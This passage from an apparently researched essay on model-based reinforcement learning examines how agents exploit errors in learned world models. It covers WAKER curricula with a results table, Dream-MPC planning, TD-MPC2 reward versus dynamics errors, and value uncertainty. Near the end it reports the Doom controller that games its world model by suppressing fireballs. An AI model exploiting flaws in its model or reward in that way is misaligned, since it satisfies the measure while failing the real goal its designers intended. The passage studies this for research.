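Frauenknecht and colleagues therefore let the length of a simulated run depend on how uncertain the model is. Their agent ends a run when disagreement among the models passes one threshold, or when the uncertainty accumulated over the run passes another. The agent can look far ahead in familiar situations but stops quickly in unfamiliar ones.

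One test used the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that falls over easily. The agent collected data on the robot, trained its ensemble, practiced in many parallel simulations, and went back to the robot for more data. After 11 minutes of experience on the robot, its policy raced substantially better than a conventional controller that plans ahead. This is stronger evidence than a score in a simulator, because the physics was real, but the comparison does not show how much the stopping rule contributed. The method also assumes that the ensemble is right on average wherever its members agree, which is false when they share an error.

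An agent can also reduce its errors by choosing where to collect data. In *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023) let an agent explore many versions of an environment before it learns its task. Their method, WAKER, estimates the world model's error in each version from the disagreement within an ensemble, and has the agent spend more time where the estimate is high. They compared WAKER with picking versions uniformly at random and with using only the most complex version.

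The scores below are averages over the worst 10 of 100 test environments. In the first two tasks, the agent pushes colored blocks into place. In the others, a simulated robot moves over uneven ground.

| Task | Random choice | Hardest version only | WAKER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks with a point-shaped robot | 0.397 | 0.240 | 0.711 |
| Sorting blocks with a car | 0.665 | 0.041 | 0.894 |
| Walking | 749 | 543 | 818 |
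| Standing on one leg | 662 | 507 | 640 |

WAKER did better on most tasks and also reduced the world model's prediction errors on the worst tenth of runs, which suggests that the better predictions caused the better scores. Using only the hardest version worked badly because the world model then had little experience of the others. With one more block than the agent had seen in training, WAKER still averaged 0.530 across the tasks with the point-shaped robot, compared with 0.329 for random choice. The choice of environment was not enough by itself, since when the agent moved at random within each environment, its score for sorting blocks with the point-shaped robot was close to zero with both WAKER and random choice.

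The theory behind WAKER gives a weak guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss from planning with the world model is at most

4γ/(1 − γ)² × (average prediction error)

where an exploration policy that looks for the model's largest errors determines the average. For a discount factor γ of 0.99, the multiplier is 39,600. The largest possible total reward is 100, so an average error of one in a thousand still allows a loss of about 40. The proof also assumes that the agent can represent everything relevant about the state, which rules out cases like the coated probe.

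WAKER relies on disagreement between its models, so like RENEW it can miss errors they all share. Exploration outside a simulator can also do lasting damage. Frauenknecht and colleagues mention a safety filter that learns to block actions leading to failure or to uncertain parts of the model. They report that it reduced failures a hundredfold compared with methods that only limit the average number of failures.

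### A planner that exploited its model very little

An agent that optimizes against a learned model does not always exploit the model's errors. Spieler and Behnke looked for such exploitation on Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings a two-part pendulum upright. They used a version of their planner without the penalty for uncertainty, and the difference between predicted and actual returns was still small across three trained agents with ten test episodes each.

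Two features of the planner may explain this. It looks only 15 steps ahead, and it replans after every action, so it can correct a bad prediction as soon as the real pendulum moves differently. Replanning protects against model error only if the resulting mistake is visible and reversible.

A third reason is probably that Dream-MPC searches so little. It starts with five plans from a learned policy and improves each once, which takes 75 evaluations of the world model per decision. Two older planners in the same comparison use 120,000, which gives them many more chances to choose a plan whose value the model greatly overestimates. Dream-MPC resembles a quantilizer because it stays near a distribution of actions that already works fairly well. However, it lacks a quantilizer's guarantee because the learned policy was trained in the same world model.

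Some evidence suggests that more optimization would have hurt performance. In tests with another world model, planning further ahead or refining the plans more times lowered the score on some tasks. Spieler and Behnke think the model may be inaccurate over runs longer than those it trained on. But this kind of planner follows gradients, which become less reliable in long simulations, so the lower scores aren't necessarily due to exploitation of the model's errors.

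A world model can also predict a policy's return accurately while the agent is still far from solving the task. On Acrobot, this version had a small gap but averaged only 147 out of a possible 1,000, which was the best score among the seven methods compared. Spieler and Behnke expect that the models for other tasks may be less accurate than the one for Acrobot.

### Correct rewards with wrong consequences

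Some of these systems also learn to predict reward, and they can do so accurately even when their world model is bad. Vakalis compared five published versions of TD-MPC2, of different sizes, on a task in which a simulated cheetah has to run. All five predicted rewards with little error. Their errors in predicting how actions change the cheetah's motion varied much more, and versions with larger errors of this kind scored lower, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The largest version was among the best at predicting rewards but the worst at predicting motion, and its running score collapsed.

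These results give a real example of the split between P(o|a) and u(o) in the expected-utility rule, though five related models on one task can't establish a general pattern. A designer who tested only whether the system recognized good outcomes would have rated the largest version highly.

In a finer test, Vakalis started the simulator and a world model from the same state, applied the same pushes to the cheetah's joints in both, and compared the effect on its speed five steps later. Three separately trained copies of LeWorldModel could represent the current speed, but their predictions of how the pushes would change it were worse than predicting no change. The part of the predicted change in the model's internal state that concerned speed pointed in the wrong direction and was about twice as large as it should have been. A general check of prediction accuracy could easily miss this error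 because the overall predicted change was close to the real one.

Five copies of a second model, PreJEPA, made less accurate predictions than a reading of the real final state would allow, but none failed as badly. On a different task, one of three copies of LeWorldModel failed that badly. Yet LeWorldModel had less than half of TD-MPC2's error on the cruder measure of consequence errors. How reliable a world model appears therefore depends partly on which actions and outcomes the researchers test.

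### Uncertain values in the same experiments

None of these experiments makes an agent act while it is unsure both what people want and what its actions will do. The experiment by Rigter and colleagues comes closest. Its agent explores before it receives a reward function, and the limit on its loss holds for any reward function it might later receive. This is useful if the designers do not yet know what they want, because better predictions help under all the value hypotheses. But the agent receives one definite task before it has to act, so it never has to weigh one value hypothesis against another.

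The Doom experiment suggests that uncertainty about the goal would not have prevented the failure. Suppose Ha and Schmidhuber had been unsure whether the player should survive as long as possible, avoid injury or keep as far as possible from any fireball. The controller's trick satisfies all three goals in the model, because it keeps fireballs from forming. Averaging over the goals would therefore have ranked the trick at or near the top, and the player in the real game would have died just as quickly.

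Researchers can diagnose the Doom failure because they know the reward and can watch the fireballs disappear in the model's images. Diagnosis is harder when nobody can read a deployed system's learned goals and predictions. If such a system does damage, it may have expected a harmless result, or it may have expected the damage and given it little weight. By Baccelli's argument, both explanations can fit the same choices, so researchers could rarely tell which is right from a record of one incident.

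An experiment could test uncertainty about both goals and dynamics by hiding the true goal and the true dynamics from the agents. Researchers might give some agents one world model and others several, combine each with one or many value hypotheses, and score all the agents by the true goal in the real game. They would also have to vary how widely the agents search and include flaws that every world model shares. If many value hypotheses reduced the loss even when an agent had only one flawed world model, that would count against the argument that value uncertainty does not help with prediction errors.
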